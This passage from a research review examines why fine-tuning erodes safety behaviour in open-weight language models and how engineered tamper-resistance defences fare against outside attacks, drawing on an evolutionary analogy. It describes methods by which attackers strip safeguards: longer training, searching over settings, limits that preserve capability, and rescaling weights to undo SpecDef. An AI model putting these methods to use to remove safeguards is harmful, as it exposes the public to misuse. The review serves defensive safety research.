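*Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes* (Wang and DuBose, 2025) models characteristics that organisms show only in some conditions, such as a defence that an animal grows only when predators are near. In the model, an organism has a set of underlying traits. A share *r* of each trait's effect goes to the conditional characteristic, and the rest goes to a characteristic that is always in use. Each characteristic has an ideal form, and fitness falls as mutations move the characteristic away from that form.

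They simulated 1,000 asexual organisms with 20 traits for 50 generations, during which none used the conditional characteristic. It deteriorated quickly when it shared no traits with the other characteristic, more slowly when it shared some, and slowest when most traits contributed about equally to both.

They also derived a formula for a single trait. With the simulation's settings, it gives these values for the fitness of the conditional characteristic, where 1 means undamaged:

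| Share of the trait's effect in the conditional characteristic | Unused for 50 generations | Unused for 500 generations | Used a tenth as often as the other, 50 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Half | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The shared trait stops deteriorating because selection on the characteristic in use removes damage as fast as mutation causes it. Some of the early advantage is built into the model, since each mutation has only half as much effect on the conditional characteristic. Even without selection, the shared trait would score 0.89 after 50 generations, but it would fall to 0.53 after 500, so selection provides most of the protection over longer periods. The last column shows that occasional use helps an unshared trait but doesn't further protect a half-shared one.

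When Wang and DuBose let the sharing mutate, the conditional characteristic deteriorated faster. Selection kept the sharing fairly stable if the ideal for the characteristic in use stayed close to its present form, but if the ideal was far away, selection shifted the traits towards one characteristic or the other, and the two separated. No one has yet tested these predictions in living organisms.

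The second case is closer to fine-tuning. A customer who trains a model on radiology reports wants it to do something it doesn't already do well, so training changes the skill being used rather than keeping it constant.

### How much safety is lost

Measurements of how much safety is lost vary widely, even for the same models and dataset. Guo and colleagues repeated their Alpaca experiment with Dolly, another collection of harmless instructions and answers. After 100 examples, harmful compliance rose from 6% to 67% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 7% to 74% in Qwen2.5-7B. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* reports much smaller rises for the same two models after training on 3,000 random Dolly examples, from 3% to 10% and from 2% to 13%. The larger rises came from fewer examples, so the amount of data isn't what matters most. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate 2.5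 times as high, went through the data five times instead of three, and tested the models on different harmful requests.

How much safety fine-tuning removes also depends on the model. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, training on 100 school maths problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's average harmfulness from 1.2 to 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama-3.2-3B's rose only from 1.1 to 1.4.

Safety may not decline at all if the customer chooses the training settings sensibly. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models with LoRA and looked for the settings that gave the best results on each task. Safety usually fell during the first two passes through the data and then recovered, though they do not know why. When Llama-3.1-8B was at its best on school maths, its accuracy had risen from 46%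 to 68%, and its harmful answers only from 5.1% to 6.9%. Maths training cut Qwen3-4B's harmful answers from 27% to 8.5%.

Their results also show that some apparent losses of safety are losses of capability. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-8B seemed to give harmful answers to 36% of the safety questions, up from 7%. But many answers from the fine-tuned Qwen models were single letters, which the automatic judge often marked as unsafe.

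The training method also matters. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that models stayed as safe as before, and sometimes became safer, under reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in maths and programming. That method also penalised the models for moving far from their original behaviour, which may explain much of the result.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken other recently learned skills, though less severely. Guo and colleagues taught the two models to answer science questions, then fine-tuned them on the same 100 Alpaca examples that had removed most refusals. Accuracy on the science questions fell from 91% to 77% in Llama and from 96% to 91% in Qwen.

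### A path that bends towards safety

If safety depends on only a few of the billions of directions in which the weights can move, we might expect an unrelated task to miss them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* gives three conditions under which fine-tuning would drift into them anyway:

- A few directions account for nearly all of safety's sensitivity to changes in the weights.
- The first fine-tuning steps are almost at right angles to those directions.
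- As the weights move, the task's gradient turns towards them.

Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at zero. Training raises the task score, which is w₁ + 0.1w₁w₂, while the loss of safety is 50w₂². At the start, changing w₂ doesn't affect the score, so only w₁ moves. Once w₁ has risen, increasing w₂ also improves the score, so training starts to raise w₂ too. After a short time *t*, w₁ is about *t* and w₂ is about 0.05*t*². The loss of safety is therefore about 0.125*t*⁴, which is 0.125 at *t* = 1 and 2 at *t* = 2.

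The general result has the same form. Movement into the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time, and the loss of safety grows with the square of that movement:

loss of safety ≳ γ²t⁴/8

Here γ measures how strongly the path bends towards the sensitive directions, weighted by how sensitive they are. Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. If the first steps had already pointed towards the sensitive directions, the loss would grow with *t*², and doubling the training time would only quadruple it.

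The proof assumes that the starting model is as good as possible at the safety behaviour, that the functions are smooth, and that training takes tiny steps straight along the gradient. It covers only an initial period of unknown length. It also measures safety by the probabilities of good answers, which can fall before the model complies with any harmful request. The bound on the loss of safety allows for an error that grows with the cube of the distance moved, and very early in training this error could be larger than a fourth-power term. The law is therefore better read as a plausible mechanism than as a guaranteed minimum.

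The experiments test only part of this. Gradients from 100 safe answers were concentrated in a few directions, as the first condition requires, although 100 gradients can't span more than 100 of the 4,096 dimensions measured. The researchers then calculated how far each fine-tuned model had moved in the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, this distance mostly separated datasets that did a lot of damage from those that did little, but one set of 100 damaging Alpaca examples looked harmless. With LoRA, the relationship was unclear. Measuring γ would have taken too much computation, so nobody has shown that the path bends or that safety falls with the fourth power of time.

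Other measurements fit the second condition poorly. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's weights drifted in a harmful direction from the start, but its safety collapsed only as the drift slowed. This looks more like a model crossing a threshold than a path changing direction. However, the direction in which harmful training moves the weights may differ from the directions to which safe answers are most sensitive.

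### A fault in the last step

Guo and colleagues agree that safety depends on few directions, but give a different explanation for the sharpness. Extra safety training made refusals less sensitive to changes in the weights, by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Sensitivity in the last layers rose sharply only during harmless fine-tuning.

They call the disrupted step between recognising harm and refusing "safety routing". To find it, they estimated which first word the model favoured at each layer. In its late layers, the safe model favoured words that begin a refusal. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still rose, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and went higher.

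They also copied the activity of single layers from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer restored 97% of the original preference for refusing, but this was almost guaranteed because after that layer the model only converts its activity into word probabilities. Better evidence comes from starting the answer with an apology, which cut harmful compliance from 60% to 2% in one fine-tuned model without changing its weights, but only from 86% to 35% in another.

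On this account, part of the coupling holds, since the fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests. The failure is in how the model begins its response. Refusals share that step with every other response, so instruction data such as Alpaca, which train the model to start answering at once, also weaken refusals.

### A pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a different explanation, which they call elasticity. They treat a model as a way of compressing its training data, since a model that predicts a text well can be used to store it in less space. Under their assumptions, when a little new data is added to the training of a model that has learned from a large dataset and a small one, the model's fit to each dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. They compare this to two springs joined end to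 end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

Tice and colleagues' research models saw about 140 times as much text before post-training as in the main stage of post-training, so by this rule their fit to the post-training data would worsen about 140 times as fast as their fit to the earlier text. But the theorem describes a model trained on all the data together, whereas in fine-tuning the earlier data affect the result only through the model's starting weights.

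Ji and colleagues tested the idea by saving models at three points during fine-tuning, then training later versions on the answers of earlier ones and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Training later versions on earlier answers produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, and the earlier models' answers may simply have been easier to predict. In another test, models that had trained on more safe examples started out safer but became less safe than the others after training on unsafe ones. If this holds generally, adding more safety training of the same kind won't make safety last. Safety also fell faster at first in larger models. Both of these safety results came from training on unsafe data, however, so they provide little evidence about benign fine-tuning.

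The evidence that harmless data also pull a model back toward its pretrained state is weaker. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* compared models trained on different parts of Dolly. The models that lost the most safety gave answers closest to the pretrained model's. The comparison doesn't include how close the models were before fine-tuning, so it can't show that any of them moved closer. Wang and colleagues found that the weights barely moved forward or backward along the line that further safety training would take. If fine-tuning simply undid safety training, we would expect the weights to move backward along that line, unless the original safety training had followed a different one.

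### Shield or exposure?

Sharing machinery with capability could protect safety or expose it to change, and there are good arguments for both. In Wang and DuBose's model, random mutation damages everything and selection repairs only what is in use, so a trait is protected when it shares machinery with something in use. Fine-tuning by gradient descent mostly leaves weights unrelated to the task unchanged, so a safety mechanism that shared nothing with the task might survive without protection, in which case sharing would expose it to change.

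How well coupling protects safety should depend on whether fine-tuning changes the machinery that safety and capability share. If a model already answers the training examples well, training mostly preserves its skills, and safety behavior that relies on the same machinery should survive too. If the examples require a different kind of answer, that machinery has to change.

The Dolly experiments fit this. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, where the model's own answers differed most from the desired ones, raised harmful compliance to 18%. Examples with mid-sized gradients raised it to only 6%. Answer length may account for some of the difference. Many of the large-gradient examples had very short target answers, while the model usually wrote long ones, and Wang and colleagues found that short answers tend to produce large gradients whether or not they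 do more harm. The direction of the gradient also matters, but avoiding the worst directions isn't enough. In one test by Guo and colleagues, the 100 Alpaca examples least similar to harmful training still raised compliance in Llama to 53%, compared with 76% for random examples.

During ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a new task, sharing weights with capabilities therefore seems to expose safety to damage more than it shields it. Sharing probably protects a model's ability to recognise harm, but that ability is of little use if the model no longer acts on it. The studies that deleted weights also support this, because refusals depended partly on some weights that ordinary skills did not need, and sharing can't protect those.

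None of these studies varied the overlap between safety and capability while keeping everything else the same. A decisive experiment would start with several copies of one model, trained to have equal capability and equal refusal rates but different amounts of overlap between the two. Each copy would go through two kinds of benign fine-tuning. One would use the model's own earlier answers to ordinary questions, with small random changes to the weights at every step to imitate mutation. The other would teach a new skill in an unfamiliar format, without the random changes. The experimenters would measure refusals, recognition of harmful requests and task performance after 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 steps, and compare copies that had learned the task equally well.

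If sharing protects safety, the copies with the most overlap should keep their refusals longest in both conditions. If it exposes safety to change, those copies should lose their refusals first when learning the new skill. The argument from Wang and DuBose's model implies that more overlap should help in the first condition and hurt in the second. If that is right, a developer would need to know what customers planned to teach the model before deciding whether to couple its safety to its skills.

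## How well do engineered couplings hold under continued training?

The SEAM, CTRAP and SDD papers mostly test against attacks of a fixed length chosen by the defences' own developers. A real attacker can train for longer, try many settings and keep the best result. Nearly every defence that outside researchers have tested under conditions closer to these has failed. SDD is the only coupling they have tested with a limit on how much capability the attacker may lose, and it gave almost no protection. SEAM and CTRAP have not yet been tested this way.

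### Repeating the published tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave an early warning in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which repeated the published tests of two defences, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful questions resembles random noise. TAR simulates attacks during training, as MLAC does. Neither couples safety to capability, but both, like engineered couplings, were meant to survive fine-tuning.

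RepNoise's developers reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated the same attack with five random seeds at each of three learning rates. The published result fell within the range they found, but at two of the learning rates, the worst run left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence.

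TAR gave a similar result. It was meant to keep a model's score on a test of hazardous biology near the 25% expected from guessing. For each of three published attacks, the best of five repeats brought the score back above 60%, close to the original model's.

TAR's reported result was an average over 28 attacks, most of them variations on one method. An average is a poor guide here because an attacker can make many attempts and keep the best one. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the defence stops 80% of attempts on average, but an attacker who makes ten has an 89% chance of breaking it.

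### Searching for the worst case

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built this kind of search into their test, *TamperBench*. They applied nine kinds of tampering to each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Two kinds imitate a customer who fine-tunes on harmless data, and the other seven imitate an attacker. For each model and kind of tampering, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings, for a total of 360 trials per model.

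They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1 on how far they comply with a harmful request and how specific and convincing they are. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. From each set of 40 trials, they reported the most harmful model whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen by no more than 10% of its starting value. A model that began at 45%, for example, had to score at least 40.5%.

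All 21 models had a worst-case harmfulness above 0.74. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had already trained to resist attacks. TAR did best among these, with a worst case 0.12 below the unprotected model's 0.88. But the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the unprotected one. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

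### Holding capability nearly still

The 10% limit makes this test analogous to conditional evolvability, Hansen and Houle's measure of how much one trait responds to selection when others can't change. A breeder could run a similar test by raising 40 lines of mice under 40 different breeding plans, discarding every line whose legs shortened by more than a tenth, and weighing the lightest line left. This excludes mice that lost weight only by becoming smaller all over, just as TamperBench excludes a model that complies with every harmful request but can no longer answer chemistry questions.

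Without the limit, the test would be closer to ordinary evolvability, which doesn't account for side effects. When Hossain and colleagues selected for harmfulness alone, one kind of tampering cut Qwen3-8B's exam score from 59% to 18%. They doubt that a model this damaged would be much practical help to anyone planning harm.

Loosening the limit from 10% to 20% raised harmfulness further, especially in two smaller models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. Some increase was likely anyway, because a looser limit admits more trials and excludes none, so the maximum can't fall. But the large jumps suggest that removing the last of the safety in those two models also took away some capability, although nobody had deliberately coupled safety to capability. Any such coupling was too weak to protect the models, since harmfulness had already passed 0.74 in both under the tighter limit. The jumps may also simply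 reflect rough training that damaged everything at once.

The analogy is inexact because conditional evolvability is a rate of change, while TamperBench records how far safety can fall. The limit also applied only when choosing among finished models. A breeder who selected for leg length in every generation would do better than one who only discarded short-legged lines at the end. Similarly, an attacker who applied the limit throughout training might exceed the scores in TamperBench.

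On the other hand, one exam stands in for all of a model's capability, and conditional evolvability can only fall or stay the same as more traits are held constant. Hossain and colleagues checked the exam, MMLU-Pro, against other tests. When its score fell by at least 10%, scores for mathematics, programming, conversation and following instructions also fell by that much in 79% to 89% of cases. A large drop on the exam therefore usually came with large drops in other skills. For a coupling, though, what matters is how often another skill collapsed while the exam score held up, and the check doesn't measure that. The exam also had only 560 questions, so a model that scores 45% has a sampling error of about 2 points, while the 10% limit is only 4.5 points.

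### SDD under the same test

Hossain and colleagues also trained seven published defences themselves, each on three models, using the defence developers' recommended settings. Only SDD, which pairs harmful requests with unrelated answers, was designed as a coupling.

In the SDD developers' own test, a protected model's MMLU score fell sharply after harmful fine-tuning, which looked like a coupling at work. TamperBench's search discards any result with a fall that large. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the average harmfulness it found after malicious tampering was still within 0.04 of the figure for the same model without SDD. At least in these two models, an attacker could restore harmful behavior without such a large loss of capability.

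SDD might do better with settings tuned to each model, but when Hossain and colleagues tuned two other defences this way, harmfulness after a full-strength attack was still at least 0.82. Two of the remaining defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced capability as a coupling can, but without the protection against tampering that a coupling is meant to provide. They cut the Llama models' exam scores from around 40% to below 10% before any attack, yet average harmfulness after malicious tampering was still 0.70 or more.

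In a smaller set of trials, larger models were no harder to tamper with. Qwen3-32B reached a harmfulness of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version under the same kind of tampering. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter version. The larger models' higher scores may partly reflect better writing, since specific and convincing answers score higher on StrongREJECT. Neither large model had an engineered coupling, so these trials didn't test how well one would hold at that size.

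### Training for longer

TamperBench varied an attack's settings, whereas Zloczower and colleagues varied its length. They applied six defences, including CTRAP and SDD, to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each protected model for three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, at three learning rates, and measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points during training.

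In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, with an average rise of 0.37 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six protected models finished within 0.013 of the unprotected one. VAA, which trains a model to keep refusing when its weights change slightly, did best. It kept harmfulness low throughout the run on Zephyr-7B but not on the other models.

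In several runs, harmfulness rose only as capability fell. A working coupling should produce this pattern, but the training data were entirely harmful, so nothing in the training selected for keeping capability. The mice in the earlier example also lost leg length before regaining it. These runs therefore don't show that an attacker who tried to preserve capability would have failed.

Zloczower and colleagues trace the weakness to timing. The developer has to set the defence before release, and the attacker decides afterwards how long to train. In the breeder's terms, the developer chooses the G-matrix for the first generation only. CTRAP simulates one harmful training step, and SEAM sets the angle between two gradients at the released weights, but nothing maintains either coupling once further training changes the weights.

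The same gap between developers' claims and outside results appears across the field. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers often report that a defence survives thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers have confirmed at most several hundred steps. Casper (2025) gave a lower figure in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, of a few dozen steps or perhaps a couple of hundred.

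Comparing examples with steps exaggerates the gap, because a step usually processes a batch of examples. With 32 examples per step, 300 steps would use 9,600. The comparison is fairer for TAR, where both figures are in steps. Its developers claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, and Qi and colleagues overcame it with attacks of 1,000. Casper and colleagues add that defences that last longer tend to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency, as TAR did in TamperBench.

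All these tests involve training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that a coupling defined over training steps does not protect against attacks that involve no training.

### Couplings that still lack a proper test

No engineered coupling seems to have had an outside test that was both long and designed to preserve capability. SDD comes closest, with one test of each kind:

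| Method | Outside test with long training | Outside test with a limit on capability loss |
|---|---|---|
| SDD | Yes | Yes, in a separate study |
| CTRAP | Yes | No |
| SEAM | No | No |

SEAM is the most important omission because its developers have the strongest evidence for a real coupling. Feng and colleagues tested a version of it against harmful fine-tuning, as part of a combined defence, but they left out the term that makes harmful answers less probable, so their result doesn't show how SEAM performs as published. Their other test of SEAM and CTRAP used reinforcement learning, which neither method was built to resist. TamperBench and the three-pass study also left out MLAC and Token Buncher.

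SEAM might still last longer than SDD, since the missing test could have gone either way. But good results from a method's own developers are weak evidence in this field. RepNoise and TAR both looked strong until someone else tested them. The same caution applies to *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which describes a newer defence under which harmful fine-tuning caused no rise in harmful answers in any of six combinations of model and dataset.

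### What theory rules out

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked how far a developer can slow fine-tuning in principle. Rosati had earlier helped develop RepNoise.

Gradient descent has to take short steps where the slope of the loss changes sharply, or it risks overshooting. If *L* is the greatest curvature of the loss, a safe step size is about 1/*L*. For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the worst-case number of steps grows with the square root of *L* even for the best gradient-based method, so 100 times the curvature means about ten times as many steps.

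A developer could also try to make the attacker's training get stuck at poor weights, or start it far from the weights it needs. Rosati and colleagues argue that neither approach is promising, because points where training gets stuck are rare and hard to find in large networks, and a pretrained model's weights are already close to ones that suit most new tasks.

They therefore concentrated on curvature. Their method, SpecDef, multiplies part of some weight matrices by a huge number and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model's answers stay the same. At a high enough setting, harmful fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B broke down at all five learning rates they tried. In a separate check, scores on ordinary tests changed by no more than about a point. However, SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning.

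They then proved that a well-informed attacker can undo this kind of protection. The proof makes three main assumptions:

- The attacker has the weights and understands the defence.
- The data have a maximum size.
- The parts of the network other than its weight matrices can't greatly magnify a signal or its rate of change.

Under the last two assumptions, rescaling the weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature without limit while leaving the model's answers unchanged. If the largest scaling factor in those matrices is *M*, an attacker can reduce it to the *k*th root of *M* by making the model about *k* times larger.

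This favours the attacker over the developer, because squaring the strength of the defence only doubles how much larger the attacker must make the model. Reducing a factor of a million to 10 takes a model six times larger, and reducing a trillion to 10 takes one 12 times larger. In an experiment on a model with 360 million weights, making the defence 100 times stronger meant the attacker had to make the model about ten times larger instead of about four.

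The result shows that slower training alone can't guarantee protection against a skilled attacker, though it may still delay one with little skill or computing power. The result doesn't apply directly to SEAM, which doesn't rely on curvature, but Lande's equation gives a separate reason to doubt SEAM. If an attacker holds capability constant, an imperfect correlation also only slows training.

### The case for delay

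Many developers of these defences don't claim that they are permanent. Casper and colleagues, who include several such developers, write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2025) presents TAR as evidence that progress is possible. Qi and colleagues accept that a defence may make attacks harder for some attackers without stopping the best ones. They compare it to a safe with a TL-15 rating, which certifies that the safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and they would like claims about models to be as specific.

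Rosati and colleagues measured how much present methods delay relearning by counting the training steps needed to bring a model's score on hazardous biology above 60%. At four of five learning rates, TAR took between three and seven times as many steps as an unprotected Llama model, partly because it started from a lower score. At the lowest rate, it had not passed 60% after 510 steps.

By Lande's equation, a coupling with a correlation of about 0.87 would slow an attacker who holds capability constant by a factor of four. That would deter few people, because Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Delay alone would raise the cost to thousands of dollars only if the correlation were about 0.995 and the attacker couldn't make up the time with a higher learning rate.

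The cost of breaking a coupling also matters less when attackers share their results, because once one person has paid it, everyone else can download the resulting model. Casper counts roughly 7,000 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, that their makers had fine-tuned to lack safeguards. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* adds that an attacker can get engineering help from another AI model. Skill is then not much of a barrier, which leaves only the cost. The post calls the present barriers "frighteningly low".

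A coupling that only delays the loss of safety is more useful against accidents than against deliberate attacks. A customer who fine-tunes a model to sort invoices doesn't search through 360 combinations of settings for the most harmful one. Hossain and colleagues tested a milder attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the data were harmful. A tuned version of Booster, a defence designed to slow harmful learning, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, although it failed against the full-strength attack. A coupling that an attacker could break quickly might still protect ordinary customers, provided that it didn't damage the skills they were paying for.

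The most durable defense against deliberate misuse so far is to leave dangerous material out of the pretraining text. Casper estimates that filtering training data carefully improves resistance about tenfold. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing knowledge, which is harder than restoring its willingness to share it. But Casper and colleagues report that filtering works for whole scientific fields and not for dispositions such as refusing harmful requests. A model that never learned about biological threats can also still answer questions about them if someone gives it the right textbook.
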